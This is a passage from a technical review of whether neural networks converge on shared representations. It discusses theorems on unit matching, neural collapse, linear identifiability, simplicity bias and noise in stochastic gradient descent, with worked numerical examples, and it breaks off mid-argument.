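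Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that accurate prediction gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, though the guarantee is weaker for rare tokens. In a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between their contexts. But Wang notes that prediction alone does not determine a unique coordinate system, because the token vectors can undo any stretching of the context vectors. Tens of thousands of tasks leave the same freedom as two tasks did in the plane. Other features of a model may reduce this freedom. For example, Wang argues that repeatedly applying the same block of layers favours some of the equivalent representations over others.

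### From linear agreement to matching units

According to these results, tasks can force two networks to agree up to a linear map. Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear agreement sometimes implies a closer match. They turn the contravariance principle into theorems about networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU.

The theorems measure a task's difficulty by the number of ReLU units it requires. Yamins and Nayebi count a unit as used only if its weighted sum changes sign across the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output some weight. If the sum were positive for every input, ReLU would have no effect on it. The difficulty of a task for a given layer, written m, is the smallest number of used units in that layer with which a network of that design can bring the loss below a chosen level. A task that needs only three used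 units in a layer is easy for that layer, however many units the layer contains.

The first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned, or linearly matched, at two adjacent layers, before and after a nonlinear step. Every used unit in the first network then has its own counterpart in the second. With ReLU, the counterparts can differ in scale. If d is the number of units in the first network's layer and AxisAlign is the fraction of them with a counterpart, then

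AxisAlign ≥ m/d.

If a task requires the network to use 384 of a layer's 512 units, the theorem guarantees that at least 75 per cent of the units match. If the task requires only 51, the guarantee falls to about 10 per cent.

The proof for ReLU relies on bends, the points where a unit's weighted sum passes zero and its output changes from flat to rising. In the plane example, units that compute x₁ and x₂ produce bends along the two axes. If a second network uses the same plane turned by 45 degrees, its bends run along the diagonals. A linear map connects the two networks before the ReLU step but not after it, because a linear map cannot move, create or remove a bend. Networks connected by linear maps both before and after ReLU must therefore have their bends in the same places, and two weighted sums that are zero for the same inputs are multiples of each other. Real networks never agree exactly.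 In an approximate version of the theorem, the guaranteed fraction shrinks as the linear mismatch grows.

This rules out rotations but still allows units to be rescaled. For example, the representations (3x₁, x₂) and (x₁, 3x₂) are strongly aligned even though their kernels differ. A network can also contain several copies of a unit, which gives that unit more influence on the kernel. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that such differences can make functionally equivalent networks look very dissimilar when their kernels are compared, and they propose ways of removing the differences first. Their theorem is therefore about matching units, not the matching neighbours that Huh and colleagues used to measure convergence.

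The theorem also assumes linear agreement at two layers. A second result, the "zippering" theorem, derives this from agreement at the end of the network. The name comes from a pattern that Thobani and colleagues found in image classifiers with different seeds. The networks nearly agree linearly before each nonlinear step, agree less after it, and agree more closely again at the next set of weighted sums.

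Suppose two networks agree linearly at their last layer, as two good solutions to one task plausibly would. The values at that layer are sums of nonlinear functions computed by the units in the layer below. If the layer below is minimal, meaning roughly that none of its units is redundant, then in general only one set of such functions adds up to a given result, so both networks must have the same units there. They therefore agree linearly at that layer too, and the same argument can be repeated for each earlier layer, back to the input.

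An approximate version allows for a mismatch e at the last layer. The fraction of matching units in a layer further up is at least

1 − e²P² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where θ is the required accuracy of a match and P is the factor by which the mismatch can grow on the way up. If the mismatch can double at each layer, P² is about a thousand after five layers. The bound could then be useless for a deep network unless the last layers agree very closely. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the growth factors for standard designs.

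The result is different for transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Linear agreement passes up through the stream, but the theorems do not imply that its individual coordinates match, because the stream does not go through a nonlinear operation one coordinate at a time. Yamins and Nayebi use this to explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no matching coordinates in the residual streams of vision transformers. Units can still match inside the blocks that write to the stream, and the theory also predicts a match between attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input.

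Yamins and Nayebi say it remains to be checked whether trained networks, and brains, are close to minimal, and whether training avoids the exceptional weight settings for which the zippering theorem fails. These settings take up no volume in the space of all weights, but training does not choose weights at random, so it could still reach them. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect a bias towards them. Nobody has measured m for a large network either. They suspect that m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that the added units are useful. To test this, they suggest removing units or retraining narrower networks. As indirect support for the theory, they cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more alike, although the weights became less alike.

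Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems apply only to networks that solve the same task. Yamins and Nayebi point out that *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead makes a claim about networks that learn different tasks from a common world, and they consider the support for that claim mainly empirical so far. A vision model and a language model have no common output from which agreement could spread.

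The bound also depends on the network's width. If a task requires 384 units, the guaranteed match is 75 per cent in a layer of 512 units but only 25 per cent in a layer of 1,536. Cao and Yamins similarly suggested that a network's solutions are most constrained when it is just large enough for the task. On this account, extra capacity weakens the pressure to converge unless harder tasks use it.

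## The case for capacity: larger models can reach a common optimum

Cao and Yamins expected networks to match best when they are just large enough for their task. The capacity hypothesis predicts that still larger networks match better, because they can come closer to a common optimum. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, this prediction also depends on enough data and good optimization.

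For example, suppose two kinds of model are fitted to the curve x² for x between 0 and 1. One can only produce a staircase with equally wide steps, and the other can only produce joined straight lines. With one piece each, the best staircase is the constant 1/3 and the best line is x − 1/6, and the root-mean-square difference between them is 0.29. With ten pieces each, the difference falls to 0.03.

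More capacity can also reduce differences between models that come from their training data. A single line fitted mainly to inputs near 0 is nearly flat, while one fitted mainly to inputs near 1 is steep. Ten joined lines can follow the curve at both ends, so their fit depends less on which inputs were more common.

### A bound on the difference between outputs

Under squared error, part of the argument has a short proof. Let f*(x) be the average of the correct answers y for input x, which is the best possible output. For any model f,

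E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − f*(x))²] + E[(f(x) − f*(x))²].

The cross term is zero because y − f*(x) averages to zero for every input. The first term on the right is the lowest loss any model could reach, so the second is the model's excess loss. A model's root-mean-square distance from the optimum is therefore the square root of its excess loss. By the same measure, two models with excess losses e₁ and e₂ differ by at most √e₁ + √e₂.

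If the excess losses are 0.04 and 0.01, the models are at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 apart. If they are 0.0004 and 0.0001, the models are at most 0.03 apart. These bounds hold whatever the models' designs, sizes and seeds.

Outputs can converge even if the models remain far from the optimum. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from the fact that averaging two models' outputs reduces the squared error by a quarter of their mean squared difference. Two networks with n units each, placed side by side, can compute this average with 2n units. Let R(n) be the lowest loss that any network with n units can reach. If both networks are within ε of R(n), their mean squared difference is at most

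4(R(n) − R(2n) + ε).

Suppose the best loss is 0.30 with n units and 0.29 with 2n. The outputs of two perfectly trained networks with n units then have a root-mean-square difference of at most 0.2, even if a much larger network could reach a loss of 0.05. So agreement between models of the same size is not evidence that they have reached the optimum.

The bound may shrink slowly as networks grow. Eaton and colleagues cite studies in which the excess loss falls in proportion to n^(−γ), where n is network size and γ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. With perfect training, making a network a thousand times larger divides the bound on the mean squared difference by 32 if γ is 0.5, but only by 1.4 if γ is 0.05.

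### Different hidden layers behind the same output

Both bounds apply only to outputs. A hidden layer can still contain any feature that the rest of the network does not use, as Sevetlidis (2026) notes in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*.

Larger networks have more room for features that don't affect the output. If 100 units are enough to compute the optimum, a layer of 200 can compute it with half its units and fill the other half with such features. A simplicity bias might prevent this, but some objectives don't need one because their optimum determines a hidden layer, at least up to a rotation or a linear map.

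### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers long after they stopped making errors on the training data. In the last hidden layer, all the examples of a class moved towards a single point. The points for different classes became equally distant from one another and as far apart as possible, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class vectors, measured from their common centre, is −1/(K − 1). Two fully collapsed networks with the same classes have the same kernel on the training data, apart from scale, so the CKA between them is 1.

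*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that this arrangement is optimal in a simplified model that treats the vectors in the last hidden layer as free variables. With weight decay and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the only global minima are arrangements of this kind. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss still decreases in some direction. Treating the vectors as free amounts to assuming that the network is powerful enough to produce any vectors at that layer, as *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) explains. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) remove this assumption in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They prove that the global optima of these networks are approximately collapsed, and get closer to exact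 collapse as depth increases.

These results depend on the weight penalty as well as on capacity. Without a penalty, a network that classifies every example correctly could keep lowering its cross-entropy by enlarging its vectors, and would never reach a minimum.

The agreement is also limited. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed on its training images but not on test images. In a collapsed layer, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks, so the shared kernel encodes only which examples have the same label. The mutual nearest-neighbour score could still be low, because tiny remaining differences within a class determine which examples are neighbours.

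### Linear identifiability

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove a result for a family of models that includes classifiers, some contrastive learners and language models such as GPT-2. In a language model with context vector f(x) and token vectors g(y), the scores of two tokens a and b determine the ratio of their probabilities:

log [ p(a|x) / p(b|x) ] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

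If two models give the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. When the context vectors have M dimensions, comparing M pairs of tokens gives M linear equations. These determine the context vector f(x) if the differences between the token vectors are linearly independent in both models. A single invertible linear map then turns every context vector of one model into the corresponding vector of the other.

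The proof requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. Language models easily meet this requirement, but a ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer does not, because its probabilities give only nine independent equations for 512 unknowns. Widening that layer leaves more of the representation undetermined.

The theorem covers only the last hidden layer. When Roeder and colleagues compared four GPT-2 models of different sizes, the last hidden layers were much closer to being linearly related than the three earlier layers they tested.

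The theorem also requires identical probabilities, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical ones are not enough. In its construction, the inputs form one cluster per label, and two models arrange the clusters in different orders. If the correct label receives almost all the probability, the loss hardly depends on how the models divide the rest among the wrong labels, even though that division reflects which clusters are neighbours. As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between their representations after the best linear maps never rose above 0.001.

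They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer. Two of these networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships while the other placed them between cars and horses. The average correlation after the best linear maps was 0.55. Two units are very few for ten classes, and the networks' predictions still differed considerably, so this is not an example of two near-perfect models with different representations. But the theorem shows that when each input has one correct label, a falling excess loss does not by itself force the last hidden layers to converge.

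Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the approach to earlier layers. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and that the part of each network after a given layer stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The two layers then match, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, within a tolerance proportional to

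√(2L + L²).

If L is 0, the match is exact. If L is 0.01, the square root is 0.14, and if L is 0.1, it is 0.46. The assumption about distances also rules out unused features, because two inputs that differ only in such a feature have different vectors but the same output. Nelson and colleagues say the assumption is difficult to test, but they were able to control it in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Pairs of autoencoders trained with different seeds matched more closely when the reconstructing half distorted distances less.

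Other objectives score the representation directly, so a low loss can constrain it more tightly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method that learns to give similar vectors to two views of a scene while keeping the coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable. The analysis assumes a world of N Gaussian variables and a representation with N dimensions. Let δ be the excess loss on the similarity objective and ρ the correlation between the variables in the two views. If the coordinates meet their condition exactly, the mean squared distance between the representation and the true variables, after a rotation, is at most D + D², where

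D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.0018, D is 0.01, so the representation differs from the true variables by a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.1. The representations of two such learners then differ by at most about 0.2 after a rotation. The capacity hypothesis depends on this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee fails if the two views show the same state, because ρ is then 1. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises this problem for another convergence proof. If every view determines the state, any function of the state assigns both views the same vector, so agreement between views cannot single out one representation.

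### The Bayesian argument

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) derives convergence from the amount of data. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every setting of a model's parameters. It multiplies each weight by the probability the setting gives to the observed data, then rescales the weights to obtain the posterior. If one setting's log loss is 0.01 higher per example than another's, its weight relative to the other falls by a factor of 2.7 after 100 examples and about 22,000 after 1,000. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true distribution.

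The paper concludes that sufficiently expressive models must learn the same function and therefore aligned representations. It also presents a "disunion theorem", under which models that differ in their ability to approximate the data learn distinct representations, and the separation between them grows exponentially with dataset size. On this account, more data should make large models more similar to each other and less similar to small ones.

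A standard condition for concentration, used in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013), is that the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the best-fitting model. The argument is simplest when there is only one best hypothesis, and *Posterior concentration and fast convergence rates for generalized Bayesian learning* (2021) requires a further condition when there are several.

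A neural network has many best parameter settings, because different settings can compute the same function. Such settings give any dataset the same probability, so data never change their relative posterior probabilities. Posterior concentration can therefore lead to a shared function, but the prior still determines how the posterior divides its probability among the internal ways of computing that function. Training also uses gradient descent, which need not choose settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

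### Whether different objectives share an optimum

Models trained on different objectives can reach the same optimum only if the objectives share one. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* makes its argument conditional on a shared optimum, which does not always exist. Suppose the correct answer to an input is 0 in 60 per cent of cases and 10 in the rest. The best output is 4 under squared error, which is minimised by the mean, and 0 under absolute error, which is minimised by the median. Two models that each minimise one of these losses will differ by 4 on that input, however large they are.

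Some losses share an optimum. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) proves that cross-entropy, squared error and two common variants of cross-entropy all lead to neural collapse in sufficiently large classifiers trained to convergence. But all four losses use the same labels, so the result does not extend to tasks as different as recognizing objects and predicting text.

Huh and colleagues prove that contrastive learners trained on images and on text have the same kernel (the inner products between representations) at their optimum, apart from a constant. The proof assumes an idealized world of discrete events, each with exactly one picture and one caption that no other event shares. The learners are trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product for two observations is the logarithm of the ratio between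 how often they occur together and how often they would by chance, plus a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, this logarithm is about 2.1 for both their pictures and their captions. However, real captions don't correspond one-to-one with pictures, and the proof doesn't cover next-token prediction, which was used to train the language models in the main experiment.

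### Parameters, width, depth and optimization

"Capacity" in this argument means the range of functions a model can compute, and parameter count is only a rough guide to it. A larger network can compute every function that a smaller one can if it extends the same design, but a billion-parameter network of one design may be unable to compute a function that a million-parameter network of another design can.

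How close a model gets to the optimum also depends on how well it is trained. With unlimited data, a model's excess loss is the excess loss of the best function in its class plus the gap between that function's loss and the loss of the function training produces. If these are 0.01 and 0.03, enlarging the class can remove at most 0.01 unless it also makes training easier. A small, well-trained model can therefore be closer to the optimum than a large, badly trained one.

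Width and depth can have different effects on hidden layers. Extra width provides spare units, and in the last hidden layer it can leave more dimensions than the outputs determine. Extra depth tightens neural collapse but also puts more steps between an early layer and the output. If each of ten steps changes distances by up to 1 per cent, the total change can be about 10 per cent, which more than triples the tolerance in Nelson and colleagues' theorem. Comparisons between small and large models usually change several of these factors at once.

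## The case for simplicity bias: networks prefer the same simple solution

Capacity alone partly determines a network's hidden layers, but it is not enough to explain why large networks would end up with the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes the bias toward simple solutions as a further reason.

In the earlier example, a network has to report x₁ and x₂. Its hidden layer could hold (x₁, x₂), the stretched version (3x₁, x₂) or, with a spare unit, (x₁, x₂, 3x₃). Whether a simplicity bias would remove the unneeded x₃ or the stretching depends on what "simple" means.

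### Four meanings of "simple"

It can't mean having few parameters. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. Researchers mostly use one of these measures instead:

- Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers compress a list of the function's outputs and measure the size of the result.
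- Rank is the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies. Effective rank also takes account of how evenly the variation is spread over those directions, and is lower when a few of them dominate.
- Weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.
- Frequency describes how rapidly the output changes as the input changes. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, and in a low-frequency function the long waves dominate.

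These measures can rank two solutions in opposite orders. The rule "answer 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1" is short, but its answer flips whenever a single input changes, so the rule has the highest possible frequency. A weighted sum with a hundred arbitrary coefficients changes smoothly but takes far longer to write down.

Rank and weight norm can also conflict. Suppose the data show that each of two inputs affects its own output with a weight of 1, but don't show how it affects the other output. A network could copy each input to its own output, which gives a matrix of rank 2 whose squared weights total 2. Or it could set both outputs to the sum of the inputs, which gives a matrix of rank 1 whose squared weights total 4. If the network computes the same maps with three linear layers, the sum has the smaller weight norm. The squared weights across all layers then total at least 6 for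 copying but as little as 4.76 for the sum, because each layer can do part of the doubling along the one direction that matters.

In the example with x₁ and x₂, the squared weights into and out of the hidden layer (x₁, x₂) sum to 4. They sum to 11.1 for the stretched version and 13 for the version with x₃. A preference for small weights therefore selects (x₁, x₂) or a rotation of it, and all such networks have the same kernel. A preference for low effective rank removes x₃, but it favours stretching and doesn't distinguish (3x₁, x₂) from (x₁, 3x₂), whose kernels differ. Evidence for one kind of simplicity bias therefore isn't automatically evidence that kernels converge.

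### Which functions random weights produce

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for the bias in networks that had received no training. Their network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions, almost all of which the network can express. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in a billion billion. In fact some functions appeared very often, and all the common ones were highly compressible. The results fitted the bound

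P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability of function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b are constants for the network. By extrapolation, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

Even with a bias this strong, random networks compute many different functions. The frequencies closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). If the law holds for all functions, two networks with independent random weights compute the same function about once in 5,000 tries. That is vastly more often than without a bias, but which function a trained network learns still depends mostly on the training data.

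The 2018 experiment could not establish that this bias makes trained networks generalize, because the researchers had no way to vary it much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it by using networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, in which larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

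Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with description length K grows as 2^K, so the probability of each one has to fall about as fast, as 2^(−K), to keep complex functions from dominating by sheer number. In the strongly biased networks, the two effects roughly cancelled, so every level of complexity was about equally likely before training. As Mingard and colleagues added training examples, the functions that networks learned became concentrated near the target's complexity. With 64 examples, though, networks with different seeds still learned many different functions.

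Random draws are informative about training only if training reaches each function about as often as random drawing does. Mingard and colleagues found this to be approximately true for their small network and cite an earlier study that found the same for larger ones. They also expect the optimizer to add its own biases, and noise in gradient descent may separately affect which function training reaches. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, proposes that networks favor simple solutions because they learn simple, structured mappings faster than complicated ones.

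### Low rank in deeper networks

The experiments on Boolean functions concern outputs. Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, presents evidence about hidden layers, which is more relevant to the convergence argument. The networks had 32 units per layer and between 1 and 16 layers. Huh drew 4,096 random settings of the weights, passed 256 random inputs through each network, and computed the effective rank of the kernel at the last hidden layer. Deeper networks tended to have lower ranks. Training moved the rank toward that of the task, but deeper networks still ended with lower ranks.

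The reason is easiest to see in a network without nonlinear steps, where each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying matrices can never increase the rank, and differences in how much the layers stretch each direction compound. If each layer stretches one direction 1.2 times as much as another, sixteen layers stretch it about 18 times as much.

Gradient descent does not appear to be essential. In linear networks, Huh found the same relation between depth and rank with five other methods, including an evolutionary search and keeping the best of 100,000 random draws. The starting weights did not fully explain the relation either. When Huh started shallow linear networks with weights as low in rank as those of a 32-layer network, they still learned higher-rank representations than deep networks did.

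To separate depth from capacity, Huh replaced each linear layer in an image classifier with several in a row, which doesn't change the set of functions the network can compute. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, accuracy rose from 57.0 to 63.5 per cent when four layers replaced each one. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for an eight-layer network and 0.4 points for an 18-layer one, but fell for a 34-layer one. Huh concludes that too many layers can make the simplicity bias too strong. Very deep networks without the usual aids to training failed to fit some linear functions of high rank.

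Low rank could explain the loss of features like x₃ that no task needs, but it does not determine which features the network keeps when any of several sets would be enough. A network that keeps only x₁ and one that keeps only x₂ both have rank 1, and the CKA between them is 0.

### Activation function, weight scale and architecture

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated networks with random weights on a grid of inputs and measured the frequency and compressibility of the resulting functions. With ReLU, nearly all the functions were simple, at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh or sine activations, more layers or larger weights made the functions much more complex. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that the weight scale mattered in tanh networks but barely in ReLU networks.

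Other components also shift the bias. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalization, which gives every activity vector the same mean and spread, removed the effect of weight scale. Multiplying activities together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Similarly, an untrained GPT-2 generated fairly repetitive sequences by default, but they became more complex when Teney and colleagues replaced its activation function with tanh or sine.

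These preferences persist through training. Teney and colleagues gave networks three versions of a task based on the remainder of a sum after division, each with a higher frequency than the last. ReLU networks could fit the training examples in all three but generalized only on the version with the lowest frequency. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on all three once the researchers scaled the function's input correctly.

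A later paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an algorithm to design an activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, starting from ReLU, the algorithm arrived at a function close to GELU, a widely used smooth variant of ReLU. For arithmetic, many tabular datasets and the prediction of numerical values, it found irregular or wave-like functions that led to more complex solutions and better accuracy. The usual simplicity bias therefore suits some kinds of data much better than others, and image tasks strongly influenced the designs that researchers settled on by trial and error.

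### Does the bias grow with model size?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* does not test its claim that the simplicity bias strengthens with network size. The evidence on width mostly suggests that the bias stays the same. In *Neural Redshift*, adding neurons to a layer did not change the complexity of random functions, because the neurons' contributions average out. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters should hardly change the probability of each one. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks behaved much like infinitely wide ones, and conclude that size is not an important factor in the basic bias.

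Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that when a two-layer network starts with small weights, its hidden units cluster early in training around a few directions. These directions do not depend on the number of units, so a wide network has, early in training, many near-copies of the features that a narrow one learns. This supports the idea that networks of different sizes converge on similar features, even if simplicity bias does not grow with size.

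Whether depth favors simplicity depends on the measure. Huh found that depth lowers the rank of hidden layers even with tanh and sine activations. In *Neural Redshift*, depth made the functions of random tanh and sine networks more complex. Both can be true because a layer can vary in few directions and still change rapidly along them. Huh explicitly makes no claim about the simplicity of the functions. Large modern models also use residual connections and normalization, which weaken the effect of depth on complexity.

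Most of these experiments used small or untrained networks, so they don't rule out a simplicity bias that grows with model size in large trained models. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) interprets recent work as showing that larger models add a simplicity bias, which helps prevent overfitting.

A constant simplicity bias might be enough for convergence if large models can express a simple solution that small ones cannot, but the bias must also outweigh the additional complicated solutions that large models can express. Suppose the probability of each K-bit function falls as 2^(−0.9K) while the number of such functions grows as 2^K. Functions of 110 bits are then, as a group, twice as likely as functions of 100 bits, so a network that can express longer functions will tend to learn them unless the data rule them out.

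### Do different architectures agree on what is simple?

Which of two solutions has the lower Kolmogorov complexity can depend on the programming language used to describe them. Changing the language changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, but that amount can exceed the difference between the solutions. Suppose functions f and g fit the data equally well. Architecture A needs the equivalent of 10 bits for f and 14 for g, while architecture B needs 16 for f and 12 for g. If each extra bit halves a function's probability, networks with architecture A would learn f 16 times as often as g, and networks with architecture B would learn g 16 times as often as f.

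Two A-networks then learn the same function 89 per cent of the time, while an A-network and a B-network agree only 11 per cent of the time. With no bias, any pair would agree half the time. If the bias doubles, so that each extra bit divides the probability by four, agreement rises to 99 per cent within a family and falls below 1 per cent between families. A stronger bias makes networks with different architectures converge only if those architectures rank the candidate solutions in a similar order.

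Real architectures differ in this respect. In *Neural Redshift*, random ReLU and tanh networks produced visibly different patterns, and some of the differences did not show up in any of the complexity measures. Teney, Jiang and colleagues showed that the choice of activation function can also affect which features a network learns to use. They trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Otherwise identical networks with an activation function designed for the purpose relied more on the photograph, but with enough training they came to depend mainly on the simpler features.

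The architectures in most studies of convergence are less varied than this. Vision transformers and language models share attention, residual connections, normalization and similar activation functions, and these common parts may be why the same solutions are simple for both. Data can also override a difference in bias when one solution fits better. In the example, the data override a four-bit preference once they favour the other function by more than four bits, but no amount of data can override the bias if the solutions differ only in their hidden layers.

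### Simple features as shortcuts

Networks could also agree on a simple pattern that has little to do with the structure of the world. If water birds usually appear against water in a set of photographs, a network can label them by the background and learn nothing about birds. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues more generally that problems that took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so an apparently simple solution probably depends on superficial features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* accepts that special-purpose systems may use shortcuts.

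The usual reply is that broad training makes shortcuts fail. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, state the trade-off in terms of compression. The cost of a model p on N examples is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a background detector takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a bird detector takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The background detector is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and the bird detector is cheaper after that. More varied photographs make the background less predictive, so the change comes sooner. L(p) depends on the learner, because a network's design or earlier training can make some models cheaper to describe.

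To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, in images where the digit's colour was also a clue to the answer. The networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and switched to shape when trained on more. In other versions, a small watermark showed which source an image came from, which helped predict its label, but using it required memorizing many patterns. In these versions, the networks relied on shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with the most data. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

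The reply therefore works for shortcuts that often fail in the training data, but not for a complicated cue that stays predictive throughout training and would fail elsewhere. More data from the same sources make the network more likely to rely on such a cue. Broader training prevents this only if the cue no longer reliably predicts the label in the new data.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still represent other features. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which networks trained on misleading correlations had also learned the relevant features, and retraining the final layer was enough to recover them. Two such networks could represent the same information about object and background but weight the two differently, like networks A and C with the four photographs.

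## The case that training noise selects the shared representation

In the example with x₁ and x₂, a preference for small weights selected a single kernel. But that kernel depends on the units used to measure x₁, so two networks whose sensors use different units could still learn different kernels. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* shows that in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps, the noise in stochastic gradient descent selects a representation that does not depend on the units.

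### The theorem

Each network computes

f(x) = M₂W_D … W₁M₁x.

Training adjusts the D matrices W₁ to W_D. M₁ and M₂ are fixed, arbitrary invertible matrices that represent the rest of a larger network. The labels are y = Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise that does not depend on x and affects every direction of the output.

Networks A and B receive different views of the data, Z_A x and Z_B x, where Z_A and Z_B are invertible matrices that can stretch and mix the coordinates without losing information. Both learn to predict the same labels. They can differ in M₁, M₂, depth, width and starting weights, as long as every layer is at least as wide as the rank of V. Under these conditions, stochastic gradient descent favours solutions in which every hidden layer of A has the same kernel as every hidden layer of B, apart from scale.

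### How the proof works

The loss alone cannot produce this agreement. It stays the same when an invertible matrix transforms a hidden layer and the next layer's weights undo the transformation. Almost all such matrices change more than the kernel's scale, so almost all minima of the loss are unaligned.

The choice among them comes from the fact that gradient descent takes steps of finite size. Each step follows the slope at its starting point, although the slope changes along the way. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, derive a correction for this. If ℓ is the loss on one example and ∇ℓ is its gradient, a step of size η has nearly the same effect as moving continuously downhill on

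ℓ + (η/4)‖∇ℓ‖².

For example, if ℓ = θ²/2, a gradient step of size 0.1 takes θ from 1 to 0.9. Following the gradient continuously for the same time takes θ to 0.905 on ℓ alone and 0.900 on the corrected loss. So, on average over the examples, stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss plus a penalty on the expected squared length of the gradient.

At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples cancel out, but noisy labels keep them from being zero. The penalty measures how widely these gradients scatter. If every step used all the data, the gradient would be zero at every minimum and the penalty would not favor any of them, so the choice among minima depends on the noise. Ziyin and Chuang call the pull toward a smaller penalty an entropic force, by analogy with physical forces that come from a system's statistical tendencies rather than its energy. The theorem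 describes the limit of small steps and unlimited training time, in which the network drifts along the minima of the loss to one with the smallest penalty.

Rescaling a neuron changes the penalty even though it does not change the loss. Multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Their gradients change in the opposite direction, so the penalty from these weights goes from P + Q to P/c² + Qc². If P is 16 and Q is 1, doubling the incoming weights makes both terms 4 and lowers the total from 17 to 8, the lowest possible value. At the best solution, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights therefore have equal expected squared gradients. Applying the same argument to transformations that mix neurons gives a balance condition for the whole layer:

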